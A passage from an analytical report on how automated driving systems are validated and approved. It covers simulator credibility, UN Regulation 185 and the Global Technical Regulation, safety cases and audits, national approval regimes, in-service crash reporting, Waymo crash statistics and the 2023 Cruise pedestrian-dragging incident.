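### Neural simulators

Some newer simulators use neural networks to produce sensor data. They can rebuild a recorded street and show it from a slightly different position, or generate scenes that nobody has recorded, as the 2026 diffusion model for risky driving scenes does. The results can look much more like real camera images than conventional computer graphics does, which makes these simulators attractive for testing perception.

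Neural simulators fit awkwardly into the existing framework. Ciuffo and colleagues reproduce a 2007 scale that grades models based entirely on physics highest and models that merely fit data lowest, because fitted models are reliable only within the range of their data. A purely neural simulator would get the lowest grade, however realistic its images were.

That grade seems too harsh for situations close to the training data. A network trained on real images may reproduce the noise and blur of a particular camera better than equations do, and engineers can check this on recordings kept out of training. The low grade is justified for situations far from the training data. A conventional simulator calculates how light reflects off a trailer it has never displayed, but nothing in a neural simulator ensures that the reflection is right.

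A simulated test can also miss weaknesses in the driving software if the developer trained the software and the simulator on the same recordings. If these contain hardly any pale trailers, the detector may never have learned to recognise one, and the simulator may draw one with too much contrast, which would hide the detector's weakness. Manufacturers that use such simulators should have to show that they trained the two on separate data, or at least test both on recordings that were not used to train either.

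### From the Space Shuttle to driver assistance

Much of this framework comes from spaceflight. NASA developed its credibility scale after the investigation into the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia in 2003. During the flight, engineers had used a model to assess damage from a piece of insulating foam hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the model's test data. The resulting standard, NASA-STD-7009, grades a model from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors, including validation, input data quality and how the model is managed.

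Ciuffo and colleagues also draw on aviation guidance and on the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, which grades six aspects of a simulation from 0 to 3 and reports the lowest, average and highest grades together. This is sensible because a simulator with five grades of 3 and a 0 for validation averages 2.5 but has never been compared with reality. The EU's two factors also appear in ASME V&V 40, a 2018 American engineering standard for computer models of medical devices, which bases the required evidence on the model's influence on a decision and the consequences of a wrong one.

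The approach has since spread to driver assistance. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises. Its Annex 5 has almost the same title as the EU's Part 4 and sets out principles for assessing the credibility of simulators. The regulation's introduction lists audits, physical tests and in-service monitoring as the pillars of the assessment, so simulation has a supporting role here too.

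In July 2024, drafters began turning earlier guidelines into credibility requirements for the 2026 UN rules on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024). The most detailed public account of these requirements is *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* by rFpro, a company that sells simulation software. It describes a draft under which manufacturers must document a simulator's assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors and explain any differences from real tests. The title is premature because neither of the 2026 texts binds manufacturers yet.

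A late amendment to the Global Technical Regulation requires documenting the scope of each simulation toolchain (the set of linked programs that runs a test) and identifying its limitations, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records. Countries approved the amendment on 24 June as part of a package. Documenting each toolchain separately makes sense because a manufacturer may use one for braking and another for cameras, and validating the first provides no evidence that the second can be trusted.

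The documented limits also affect the authority's own checks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission said in April 2026 that assessors could use virtual tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims under Regulation 185, and that it expected these tests to stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

The draft Global Technical Regulation extended credibility requirements to track and road tests (summarised in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). A track test is also a kind of model. A foam dummy car may reflect radar differently from a real one, and track staff may clean the sensors more often than an owner would.

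### Virtual tests for ordinary vehicle rules

UN regulations for other vehicle systems are also starting to allow simulation. France proposed this in 2023 for automatic emergency braking in cars, and the forum later adopted an amendment that allows virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2024). In November 2025, France proposed a general guideline on virtual approval tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3*, 2025).

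Countries and industry have discussed the proposal in a series of workshops. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that most participants in the May 2026 workshop wanted to base the common text on the new rules for automated driving instead of the emergency-braking amendment, and that the group wanted virtual testing to remain an alternative to physical testing. Britain and the European Commission have since proposed a text based on Regulation 185, while OICA, the manufacturers' association, has presented a "multi-layer" approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the participants have yet to agree on the credibility levels, the safety margins and the qualifications that authorities need, and have proposed another workshop for January.

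Simulation may be easier to justify for these systems than for an ADS. An emergency-braking test has fixed speeds and a standard target, so a manufacturer can validate its simulator against very similar physical tests. With an ADS, simulation is largely meant to cover situations that nobody has tested physically.

### Who checks the simulator

Critics can object that the manufacturer builds the simulator, chooses the comparisons, sets the tolerances and writes the handbook, while the authority mostly reads documents. The EU text supports this objection. Under the heading "Independent validation results", it requires the authority only to assess the manufacturer's documentation, though the authority may also carry out physical tests of the complete tool. It also forbids the authority to substitute its own judgement of the staff's expertise for the manufacturer's.

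The authority doesn't rely on the simulator alone. It also has to conduct or witness physical tests, and it chooses their speeds, targets and distances. The European Commission (2025) has issued further guidance on these tests. If a simulator badly misrepresented ordinary braking, the authority would probably notice that its results differed from those on the track. But the physical tests cover situations that testers can stage safely, so they provide much less evidence of the simulator's accuracy in rare situations.

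Another reply is that documents can be strong evidence if someone can check them. The manufacturer has to store its simulator versions and trace every result, so an auditor can ask it to repeat a run and see whether the result is the same. Repeating a run would expose invented or misfiled results, but it would not expose a poor camera model, because the simulator would produce the same wrong result each time.

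Few authorities could build a competing simulator, and the manufacturer knows its own vehicle best, but other specialists could still review the simulator. The maturity model that the JRC recommends gives its top grade only to simulations that have had independent peer review. That grade is meant for decisions with severe consequences. Approving a driverless vehicle is surely such a decision, yet the EU does not require independent peer review.

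Authorities could learn more from the existing tests without a simulator of their own. Before announcing the values for a track test, they could ask the manufacturer to hand over a working copy of its simulator or deposit it with a testing organisation. Someone other than the manufacturer would then enter the chosen values and record the predicted braking times and distances before the real car drove. The manufacturer could not adjust the simulator to fit the results, and the authority could measure for itself how far the predictions differed from them, at least for the situations it had tested.

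## What approval authorities require: safety cases, audits and national rules

A manufacturer needs more than test results to get approval, even if the results come from a credible simulator. It has to argue that the tests cover the right situations and that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an authority has to decide whether the argument holds. Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, which the UN's vehicle forum voted on in June 2026, base the assessment on this argument.

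Both texts require the manufacturer to have a safety management system (SMS) and to test the vehicle virtually, on a track and on the road. The manufacturer must then present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the automated driving system (ADS) is free of unreasonable risk in its stated use. Monitoring continues after release.

### The legal position in December 2026

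Regulation 185 and the Global Technical Regulation set the same technical requirements, but only the 1958 Agreement, which covers Regulation 185, provides for mutual recognition of approvals. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that this agreement has 62 parties. More than half of them voted on Regulation 185, all in favour. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the Global Technical Regulation under the 1998 Agreement.

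Regulation 185 is not yet in force anywhere. Parties have six months from 30 July to object, and 13 of the 62, just over a fifth, would have to do so to block the text. Otherwise, under the United Nations notice, the regulation would be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. It will not bind parties that object, or that agree but give notice that they do not intend to apply it from then.

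François Guichard, secretary of the working party that prepared the rules, told the news agency AFP in June that he expected them to take effect in January 2027 and that a few manufacturers were already preparing to apply. The January date fits the treaty procedure, unlike the "one month" reported by UN News (2026) and Connected Automated Driving.

### Auditing the company

An authority examines a vehicle for a limited time, but the manufacturer will keep changing the software for years. Regulation 185 therefore requires an audit of the safety management system (SMS), the manufacturer's processes for managing safety from design to withdrawal from service. According to summaries in GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance covers the company's safety policy, its recognition of the risks in its work, who is responsible for what, and how it involves staff in a culture of safety. Auditors also look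 at training and internal communication.

Two proposals from July 2026 would make this audit less demanding. One would no longer expect companies to actively develop and maintain competence through structured training, and would instead have auditors check that training plans exist and are maintained. The other, which its drafters presented as streamlining, would refer to the existence of communication channels rather than to "effective communication channels". An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a training plan exists, but could need months to find out whether it works. Under the first proposal, however, a company could satisfy the auditor with a plan that nobody follows.

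In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed extending the approach to AI through an audited "AI management system" covering data, model development, testing and changes. This would avoid product-specific AI tests and a new approval for each model update, which would help companies that retrain often. However, a company can follow a sound process and still produce a network that is worse than the previous version at detecting pale trailers. If authorities stop approving each update, they should at least require the company to repeat its most important tests on every new version and keep the results.

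### Building a safety case

A safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence (test results, analyses and records), and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. The manufacturer usually starts with a broad claim and divides it until each part is narrow enough to check.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its automated car will hit stationary vehicles on motorways no more often than its acceptance criterion allows. The safety case might support this with three narrower claims.

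| Claim | Evidence | What an assessor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects stationary vehicles in any light that its ODD includes | 3,700 recorded or staged encounters without a miss | How many of these vehicles were pale trailers seen from the side? |
| It stops in time for any vehicle it has detected | Track tests, and simulations with a margin for error | Did the tests include wet roads and worn tyres? |
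| It stops driving itself if glare blinds the camera | Drives into low sun at many angles | Can the same glare also defeat the glare detector? |

The main claim could be false even if all the evidence in this table is accurate. For example, if none of the 3,700 vehicles was a pale trailer, the evidence does not fully support the first claim. A written argument lets the assessor find this gap by comparing a specific claim with the data, which a list of passed tests would not allow.

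Doubts about individual claims also accumulate. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the three claims, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.95³, or about 86%. With 20 such claims, it falls to about 36%. A manufacturer therefore needs either evidence that justifies much more confidence in each claim than the conclusion requires, or separate lines of argument that do not all fail together. For example, an emergency brake with its own radar would still protect people if the claim about the camera were wrong.

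UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories first published in the United States in 2020, describes what a safety case should contain. It lists hazards, design weaknesses and operating problems that the safety case must either address or give a reason for leaving out, because engineers can easily overlook a subject. It does not prescribe test distances or pass marks. UL 4600 also calls for an assessor who is independent of the developers, and for measurements in service that would reveal a false claim in the safety case.

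A safety case is harder to write when one company develops the ADS and another builds the car. Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency have suggested approving an ADS as a separate technical unit, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. The supplier would then need one assessment instead of one for each vehicle type. Their paper also lists drawbacks, including suppliers that withhold information and uncertainty about legal responsibility. A claim about stopping distance depends on the car's brakes as well as the supplier's software, so at least part of the argument would have to be repeated for each vehicle type.

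### What the authority checks for itself

Under Regulation 185, a type-approval authority reviews the safety case. Under the Global Technical Regulation, a designated assessor may review it, depending on the country, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026). Sidley notes that authorities may also demand demonstrations, audits or additional tests.

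The assessor then runs a sample of tests, called confirmatory tests, to check the manufacturer's claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the European Commission's April 2026 explanation, the choice of scenarios depends on the ADS feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. The tests can take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. For example, an assessor could drive a car that is not meant to operate in fog into artificial fog and check whether the system detects the fog.

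An assessor who repeats more of a manufacturer's tests is more likely to find errors. Suppose that 5% of the manufacturer's reported results are wrong, and that repeating a test always exposes the error. Repeating 20 tests chosen at random would give a 64% chance of finding at least one wrong result, and it would take about 60 tests to raise the chance to 95%. If only 1% of the results were wrong, 20 tests would find an error less than a fifth of the time. An assessor with a small budget will probably learn more by choosing the scenarios on which the safety case depends most, although such a sample is a poor guide to the overall share of errors.

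SAE, the engineering society, proposed narrowing the purpose of these tests. Under its text, also in GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor would verify that the manufacturer's testing was "accurate" instead of "trustworthy". If the assessor wanted more scenarios, the manufacturer would supply further evidence under agreed protocols. Accuracy is easier to verify, but a company can report every result accurately and still have tested the wrong scenarios. If "agreed" means that the assessor needs the manufacturer's consent for each additional test, the assessor cannot investigate very freely.

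### How safe the system has to be

Under Regulation 185, an ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from the British Department for Transport, quotes this requirement. The regulation describes it as a general concept and does not give a rate of deaths or injuries.

Manufacturers would have to explain how they apply the concept. The draft guidance, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, allows them to use a reference driver, a description of good driving behaviour or a combination, and treats none of these as better by default. Manufacturers would also have to account for national differences.

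This freedom to choose a driver model can change which collisions count against a vehicle. In the cut-in with an 18-metre gap, the older driver model in Regulation 157 crashes and the Fuzzy Safety Model does not. A manufacturer that chose the older model could therefore classify the collision as unpreventable. Authorities should ask for results from more than one model, especially since Olleja and colleagues found in their near-crash study that the older one often brakes later than ordinary drivers.

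Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that being safer than a human driver is not a sufficient standard. A fair human baseline is hard to construct, and a reduction in total harm can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. If automated vehicles cut deaths in a city from 100 to 50 but raised deaths among cyclists from 10 to 20, the total would look like a success. Regulation 185 also requires the absence of unreasonable risk, so an authority has grounds to reject such a system, but it has to notice the problem itself.

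### Why an argument instead of pass marks

Japan's representative told the vehicle forum in March 2026 that the new texts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the SMS, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs. The main reason is the range of conditions the rules have to cover. Regulation 157 could include a formula for cut-ins because it covered one function on motorways. Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheeled vehicles, potentially in any ODD from a bus lane to a city centre at night. Nobody could write a formula for every situation in these places, and a manufacturer could pass a fixed list of tests by preparing specifically for them.

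Even basic definitions are difficult at this scale. In May 2026 an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed including animals among the "other road users" in the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* reproduces the report of the discussion, in which some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question, noting that an annex to the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. The annex improves on the catalogue of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA), which left animals out. Even without a definition that separates deer from insects, a manufacturer can explain in its safety case why its vehicle brakes only for deer.

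A safety case can also address weaknesses specific to one design, such as gaps in a detector's training data, because regulators can require the company to explain what its data contain. *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes the approach as technology-neutral and performance-based. Regulators can apply it to systems that did not exist when they wrote the rules.

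### What can go wrong with an argument

Two authorities will usually interpret a pass mark the same way. Regulation 157 gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request and specifies when the warnings must become more urgent. According to a proposal by Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, Regulation 185 does not clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. Authorities could therefore measure the driver's time from different moments. The group's proposals would define the start, require warnings to escalate, and let the ADS take back control if the driver was not steering safely.

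Britain found in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement. Manufacturers must still meet the requirements that lack an assessment provision, but each authority has to devise its own way of checking them. Britain asked whether to align, simplify or remove the section on assessment.

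Mutual recognition makes these differences more serious, because a manufacturer can choose where to apply and then use the approval to sell in the other markets too. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities also applied to countries that only receive approved vehicles, and Britain explained that they applied only to countries granting approvals. This is reasonable, because a small country should not need simulation experts to import cars, but it means that a country without such expertise has to rely entirely on the judgement of one that claims to have it.

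Industry has the opposite worry, that too many authorities will examine the same company. In September 2026 OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers, and two associations representing suppliers and trailer and body builders objected to a proposal to have the same authority certify a company's management systems and approve its vehicles. They expect it to lead to two or three approvals of the same management system. Duplicate audits would waste time that auditors could spend on the vehicle. But an authority that accepts someone else's audit may not know the company well enough to judge its safety case. The forum has put mutual recognition of the SMS on its list of further work.

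Confirmation bias may be the hardest problem to regulate. The people who write a safety case want to conclude that the product is safe, and they can collect plenty of supporting evidence without looking for evidence against it. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. A public inquiry found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it.

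An assessor who reads only the finished argument can come to share this bias, because it presents the facts in the order that best supports the claim. One remedy is to require the manufacturer to state what would prove each claim false and report how it searched for that evidence. Another is to pay an independent team to look for failures. Koopman and other critics of purely statistical standards have long worked on such methods, and UL 4600 includes several of them.

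Fixed tests are still useful in this system. If every authority ran the same 20 classes of scenario with values it chose itself, the results would show whether one authority was approving weaker systems than the others. The tests can also reveal that a vehicle is not safe enough despite a persuasive safety case, although they cannot establish that it is safe throughout its ODD.

### Guidance that will follow the regulation

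The forum is addressing uneven interpretation with a guidance and interpretation document for both texts. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the document contains explanations and examples, such as how to structure a safety case and run confirmatory tests, and creates no new obligations. Drafters worked through nearly 60 requests for changes at a meeting in Brussels in July 2026.

The guidance is still a draft. In September the working party sent it to the forum's November session as an informal paper, and a vote is possible in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). Some countries had wanted to finish earlier, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations. If Regulation 185 enters into force at the end of January, authorities can receive applications for more than a month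 before the guidance is official. They can use the draft in the meantime, but an applicant could dispute an interpretation that the forum has not adopted.

A series of workshops, which began on 15 October 2026 and can run until November 2028, lets authorities compare how they apply the rules. Canada, France and Japan chair the workshops, and OICA and the association of German inspection companies provide the secretaries. The workshops will probably do more for consistency than the guidance, provided that authorities discuss actual safety cases. Manufacturers may resist that, because a safety case describes a product's weaknesses in detail.

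The working group on the regulations will meet in The Hague from 7 December to discuss the safety case, end-to-end systems and how to assess a "competent and careful" driver, according to the agenda in GlobalAutoRegs. For end-to-end systems, Japan proposes first identifying the problems, then considering whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the texts. The forum plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, described the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

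### Who decides, and on what evidence

Countries differ in who decides whether to approve an automated vehicle and in how much evidence they require first. Several also require separate permission to use the vehicle in a particular place.

| Regime | Who decides | Main evidence | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | National approval authority | Documentation, SMS audit and physical tests | Accepted, but never as the only evidence |
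| Germany | Federal authority for the vehicle, state authority for the operating area | Safety concept and suitability of the area | EU rules apply to EU approvals |
| Britain | Approval authority, then the transport secretary | UN requirements, then a test of safe and legal driving | UN rules at type approval; details of authorisation still to come |
| Japan | Transport ministry for the vehicle, prefectural commission for driverless services | Vehicle approval and an operating plan | UN rules apply to UN approvals |
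| China | Industry ministry | National standard, including common test scenarios | One of several forms of testing |
| United States | Manufacturer at federal level; some states issue permits | Self-certification, plus whatever the state requires | No federal rule on its acceptance |

### The European Union and Germany

EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer to justify its safety concept. It also prescribes parameters for traffic scenarios, a formula for cut-ins, a minimum set of physical tests, and criteria for judging the results of virtual tests.

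The regulation's suggested acceptance criterion, one death per 10 million hours of operation, is only an example, and a manufacturer may propose another if it gives reasons. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this criterion would take about 30 million hours without a death, by the zero-event formula. Registrations are limited to 1,500 per type each year. That many vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would cover about 5.5 million hours a year and need about five and a half years to reach the total. Adding another 1,500 vehicles every year would shorten this to about three years.

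While evidence is limited, the cap still reduces the harm from a mistaken approval, even if no one knows in advance which approvals are mistaken. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles that only just met the criterion would cause about one death every two years. If the safety case were wrong and the true rate were ten times higher, the same fleet would cause about five or six deaths a year, and a fleet of 50,000 would cause about 180.

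Regulation 2026/481 lifted the small-series limit for automated valet parking in March 2026, but the limit remains for other driverless vehicles. Valet parking is a sensible place to start because the cars move slowly in a limited area and can usually stop without creating a new danger. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation 185 into its approval system soon after adoption. This would give manufacturers another route to approval, but the EU has to decide how it will fit with existing EU rules.

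German law has allowed driverless vehicles in defined operating areas since 2021, before the EU regulation existed. The federal motor authority, the KBA, grants an operating permit for the vehicle, and an authority under state law approves the area. The area approval lets someone with local knowledge consider a particular tram crossing or school entrance, which a national authority assessing a vehicle type would not see. A human "technical supervisor" must be available to deactivate the vehicle or approve a manoeuvre that it proposes, but does not have to watch it continuously.

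Germany's ordinance accepts compliance with ISO 21448, but the standard lets a company evaluate its risks without numbers, so the KBA still has to judge how good the analysis is.

### Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation to type approval. Type approval will cover the technical requirements, including those of Regulation 185. The transport secretary then decides whether the vehicle passes the "self-driving test", meaning it can travel autonomously, safely and legally on British roads. The Act also gives officials powers to monitor authorised vehicles and provides for independent investigation of incidents.

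The Act sets two aims for the safety principles behind this decision. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Britain must be better with them than without them. A system could meet one aim and not the other. For example, robotaxis might drive very well but attract so many passengers from trains that total casualties rose.

In June 2026 the UK Department for Transport proposed setting the safety standard for automated vehicles at the level of a careful and competent human driver, not higher. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents had supported this standard and 39% had opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. Industry respondents argued that nobody had defined or could measure a higher standard, and that it would conflict with the emerging international rules. The department agreed, and expects that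 a stricter standard would delay deployment and its benefits.

"Careful and competent" is not well defined either, which weakens the objection about measurement. Participants in the department's public workshops found the phrase ambiguous. They preferred to describe good driving by behaviours such as anticipating hazards, and some suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark. British agencies have since developed behavioural competencies for automated vehicles from the framework for driving examinations.

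A driving test works for humans partly because a person who handles ordinary traffic well can be expected to recognise a lorry in unusual light. An automated driving system (ADS) may not generalise in the same way, so a good test drive provides much less information about situations the drive did not include. An examiner can still observe whether the vehicle leaves room for a cyclist, which most people understand, so authorisation should rest on both observed behaviour and the safety case.

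### Japan and China

Japan also approves the vehicle and the service separately. The transport ministry approves the vehicle, and since April 2023 an operator of a driverless service has also needed permission from the prefecture's public safety commission. The commission examines the operator's plan, including the route and the people who will respond if the vehicle stops. Many of the planned services are small buses in places that lack drivers. A narrow ODD makes the safety case for these services much easier, because engineers can inspect every junction on the route.

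China has gone furthest in adding fixed requirements to the UN approach. Its industry ministry told Xinhua that China led the drafting of the core content of the Global Technical Regulation, and that China's own standard would cover level 3 and level 4 systems in more detail (*China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026). That standard, GB 44721:2026, followed a month later.

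*联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标* (刘, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, gives the ministry's description of the standard before publication. The standard covers the core of the UN text, sets separate safety floors for level 3 and level 4, and requires manufacturers to train and inform users to prevent misuse. It also adds common test scenarios to the UN's mix of audits and different kinds of tests. China had previously been cautious about automated private cars, and gave conditional permission to its first two level 3 models only in December 2025.

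With common scenarios, Chinese authorities will be able to compare manufacturers more easily than authorities that judge each safety case separately. But companies may prepare for the published scenarios and treat the rest of the ODD as less important. Whether this happens will depend on how much the testers vary the scenarios and how seriously the ministry takes the other evidence.

### The United States

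The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation but has no federal approval process for applying it. Manufacturers certify their vehicles to federal standards that mostly cover things like brakes, lamps and crash protection. No federal standard tests whether an ADS drives safely, so a robotaxi with ordinary controls can comply without any federal assessment of its driving.

In January 2026 the road safety agency NHTSA gave the public 30 days to comment on the draft. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the agency asked whether the requirements were feasible and beneficial, whether they conflicted with American standards, how they would affect innovation, and what data supported or contradicted them. The notice did not commit the agency to a rule.

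Since then NHTSA has concentrated on voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a one-year consultation, which may be extended, on new guidance for automated driving. The guidance may include chapters on the SMS, the safety case, advanced test methods and compliance with the laws of different states. American companies may therefore write safety cases much like those for Regulation 185, particularly if they want to sell abroad. But companies have less reason to look for flaws in their safety cases if no authority can reject weak ones.

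States control access to their roads and fill part of this gap in different ways. California's motor vehicle department requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs a permit from the state's utilities commission. Arizona relies much more on written company declarations. The same vehicle with the same software can therefore face two stages of review in San Francisco and very little review in Phoenix, even though its chance of missing a pale trailer would be the same in both cities under the same light and traffic conditions.

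## Monitoring in service, and what vehicles on the road have shown

Monitoring in service can show whether the manufacturer's estimates were right, provided that someone records what goes wrong and reports it.

### What a manufacturer has to report

The 2022 text of EU Regulation 2022/1426 defines a critical occurrence as a collision with the ADS engaged that leaves someone needing medical assistance, sets off an airbag in any vehicle involved, or causes physical damage above "a certain threshold". The European Commission gave no value for that threshold.

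| Deadline | What the manufacturer reports |
|---|---|
| Without delay | Critical occurrences |
| Within one month | Critical occurrences, driving outside the ODD, failure to reach a safe stop when one was necessary, and changes made to fix a significant new safety problem |
| Every year | All of these, plus misuse, tampering, repairs, cybersecurity and communication problems, and calls to a remote operator after major failures |

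The one-month deadline applies only to problems that the manufacturer needs to remedy. In the yearly report, the manufacturer gives rates per hour or per kilometre and must show that the vehicle performs no worse than the pre-release assessment suggested. Authorities can ask for the underlying data.

Yearly rates for a whole vehicle type can hide a defect introduced by one software release and removed by another two months later. Authorities should ask for separate rates for each software version.

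UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 depend even more on reports on vehicles in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance of May 2026 includes templates for these reports and thresholds for critical occurrences. Until the forum adopts the guidance, manufacturers could differ on which occurrences they treat as critical.

### How a new scenario enters the catalogue

Suppose that an emergency radar stops a car just short of a pale trailer that its camera missed, and that nobody had thought of this case before. The manufacturer would then work through these steps:

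1. **Reconstruction:** Engineers rebuild the event in a simulator and change one condition at a time until the failure disappears. This points to low contrast as the triggering condition.
2. **Description:** They write a functional scenario and add ranges for brightness, distance and speed.
3. **Frequency:** They search the fleet's recordings for similar encounters. If 3 million hours contain 600, the rate is one in 5,000 hours, and the scenario gets its own term in the risk estimate instead of being part of the unknown remainder.
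4. **Correction:** They change the software, then run the new scenario and the old ones on it.
5. **Revision:** They correct the claims in the safety case that the event showed to be wrong.

If the change fixes a significant problem that involved an unreasonable risk, the one-month report required by the EU must describe any scenario the manufacturer had not anticipated. The approving authority passes the yearly reports to other authorities and the Commission. The 2022 text does not require anyone to tell other manufacturers, whose cameras may have the same weakness.

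### The American crash reporting order

The US regulator NHTSA has collected crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021 under a Standing General Order, which differs from the EU rule in several ways.

| | EU rule, 2022 text | US order |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without a crash | Some | No |
| Distance or hours driven | Yes, as rates in the yearly report | No |
| Publication | Not required | NHTSA publishes the crash reports |

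The American order lets outsiders check a company's crash record only if the company chooses to publish its mileage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because no other company publishes its mileage.

NHTSA has been reducing what companies must report. Until it amended its reporting order in 2025, a car scraping its underside on a car park ramp counted as a crash. The amendment also removed the postcode field, which researchers need to compare crashes on similar streets, but NHTSA restored it a few months later. In March 2026 the agency asked for comments on renewing the order's requirements for three years, and received 14. It describes the new version as less burdensome and more focused on safety-critical information. Excluding scrapes makes sense, but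 a larger gap remains because crash reports don't cover very dangerous driving that doesn't lead to a crash.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
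|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human crash rates come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, both for its own fleet and for human drivers. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the rate of one crash in 200 miles would make the fleet look twice as bad as it is.

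Waymo also adjusts the human crash rates for where in each city its cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes. It could not adjust for time of day, since the mileage data are yearly averages.

People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be 74%. The correction is a national estimate and may not fit these cities. The airbag comparison does not use this correction and still shows an 82% reduction, so underreporting is unlikely to explain the result.

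The figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes a fleet with no fatal crashes.

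The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. One likely reason is that a robotaxi can do little about a driver who hits it from behind. Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault.

IIHS reached a similar result using a different method. Its researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

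Both studies rely on crash reports that Waymo wrote, and the IIHS result also depends on the researchers' judgement of what people would report. The IIHS reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was 4% higher than the human one. Still, only a very large error could account for all of an 80% reduction in injury crashes. On city streets, Waymo's cars have almost certainly injured fewer people than average drivers would have over the same distance.

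That conclusion does not extend to motorways, which Waymo leaves out because it has driven too few miles there. Waymo also combines data from all its software versions, so the averages are weak evidence of whether the latest release is safe.

The three failures below occurred in fleets operating under US rules, mostly self-certification and state permits. None of the vehicles had UN type approval, so the failures do not show whether UN or EU regulations would have prevented them, but they do test the assumptions behind scenario-based validation.

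### Cruise: a safe manoeuvre in the wrong place

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane, which belonged to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

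Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the collision for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified it as a side impact. A camera detected the woman's legs, but the software did not track her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible, because a car that blocks a lane can cause another crash. The hazard analysis should have included the effect of pulling over when someone is under the car. The driver models in UN Regulation 157 would not have helped identify this case, because they do not cover what happens after an impact.

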